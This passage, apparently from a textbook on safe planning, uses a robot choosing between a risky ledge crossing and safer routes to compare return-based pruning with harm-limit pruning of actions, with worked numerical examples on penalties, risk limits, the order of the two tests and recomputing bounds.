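Return-based pruning needs a reward that already penalizes the harm, and a large enough reward for success can outweigh any finite penalty. At p = 0.05 with a fall at −100, crossing beats walking whenever success returns more than 15.8. If the designer raises the penalty for a fall to 1,000, a success worth more than 63.2 is enough. Finite penalties are reasonable for scratches and delays, which people do trade against speed. They protect poorly against an outcome that the designer wants never to happen, because someone who later raises the reward for fast delivery may make crossing the ledge optimal without thinking about falls.

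Harm-based pruning needs a definition of harm, a limit, and separate bounds on the harm of each action. These bounds can be easier to find than bounds on return. When the engineer knew only that p lay between 0.02 and 0.3, the return test could not choose between the routes. With a limit of 1%, the same range is enough to rule out the ledge, and nobody has to assign a numerical penalty to a fall. But a limit on falls doesn't cover harms missing from the definition, and it forbids a risk of 1.1% even if the robot is carrying urgently needed medicine.

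For catastrophic actions, a limit is the better choice, and the designer can still use the return test afterwards to save time. The order matters because, at p = 0.05, the return test removes walking and waiting, and a harm test applied next would remove the ledge and leave no actions. If the harm test comes first, it removes only the ledge, and the return test then removes waiting, which leaves walking.

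The designer must also recalculate the lower bounds after the harm test. Forbidding actions can't increase what the agent can earn, so the old upper bounds stay valid, but an old lower bound may rely on an action that is now forbidden. Suppose the robot can go to the ravine or take a road worth 12, with γ = 0.9. While the ledge was allowed, going to the ravine was worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, so pruning would have removed the road. Without the ledge, going to the ravine is worth only 9, so a designer who kept the old bound would discard the better safe route.
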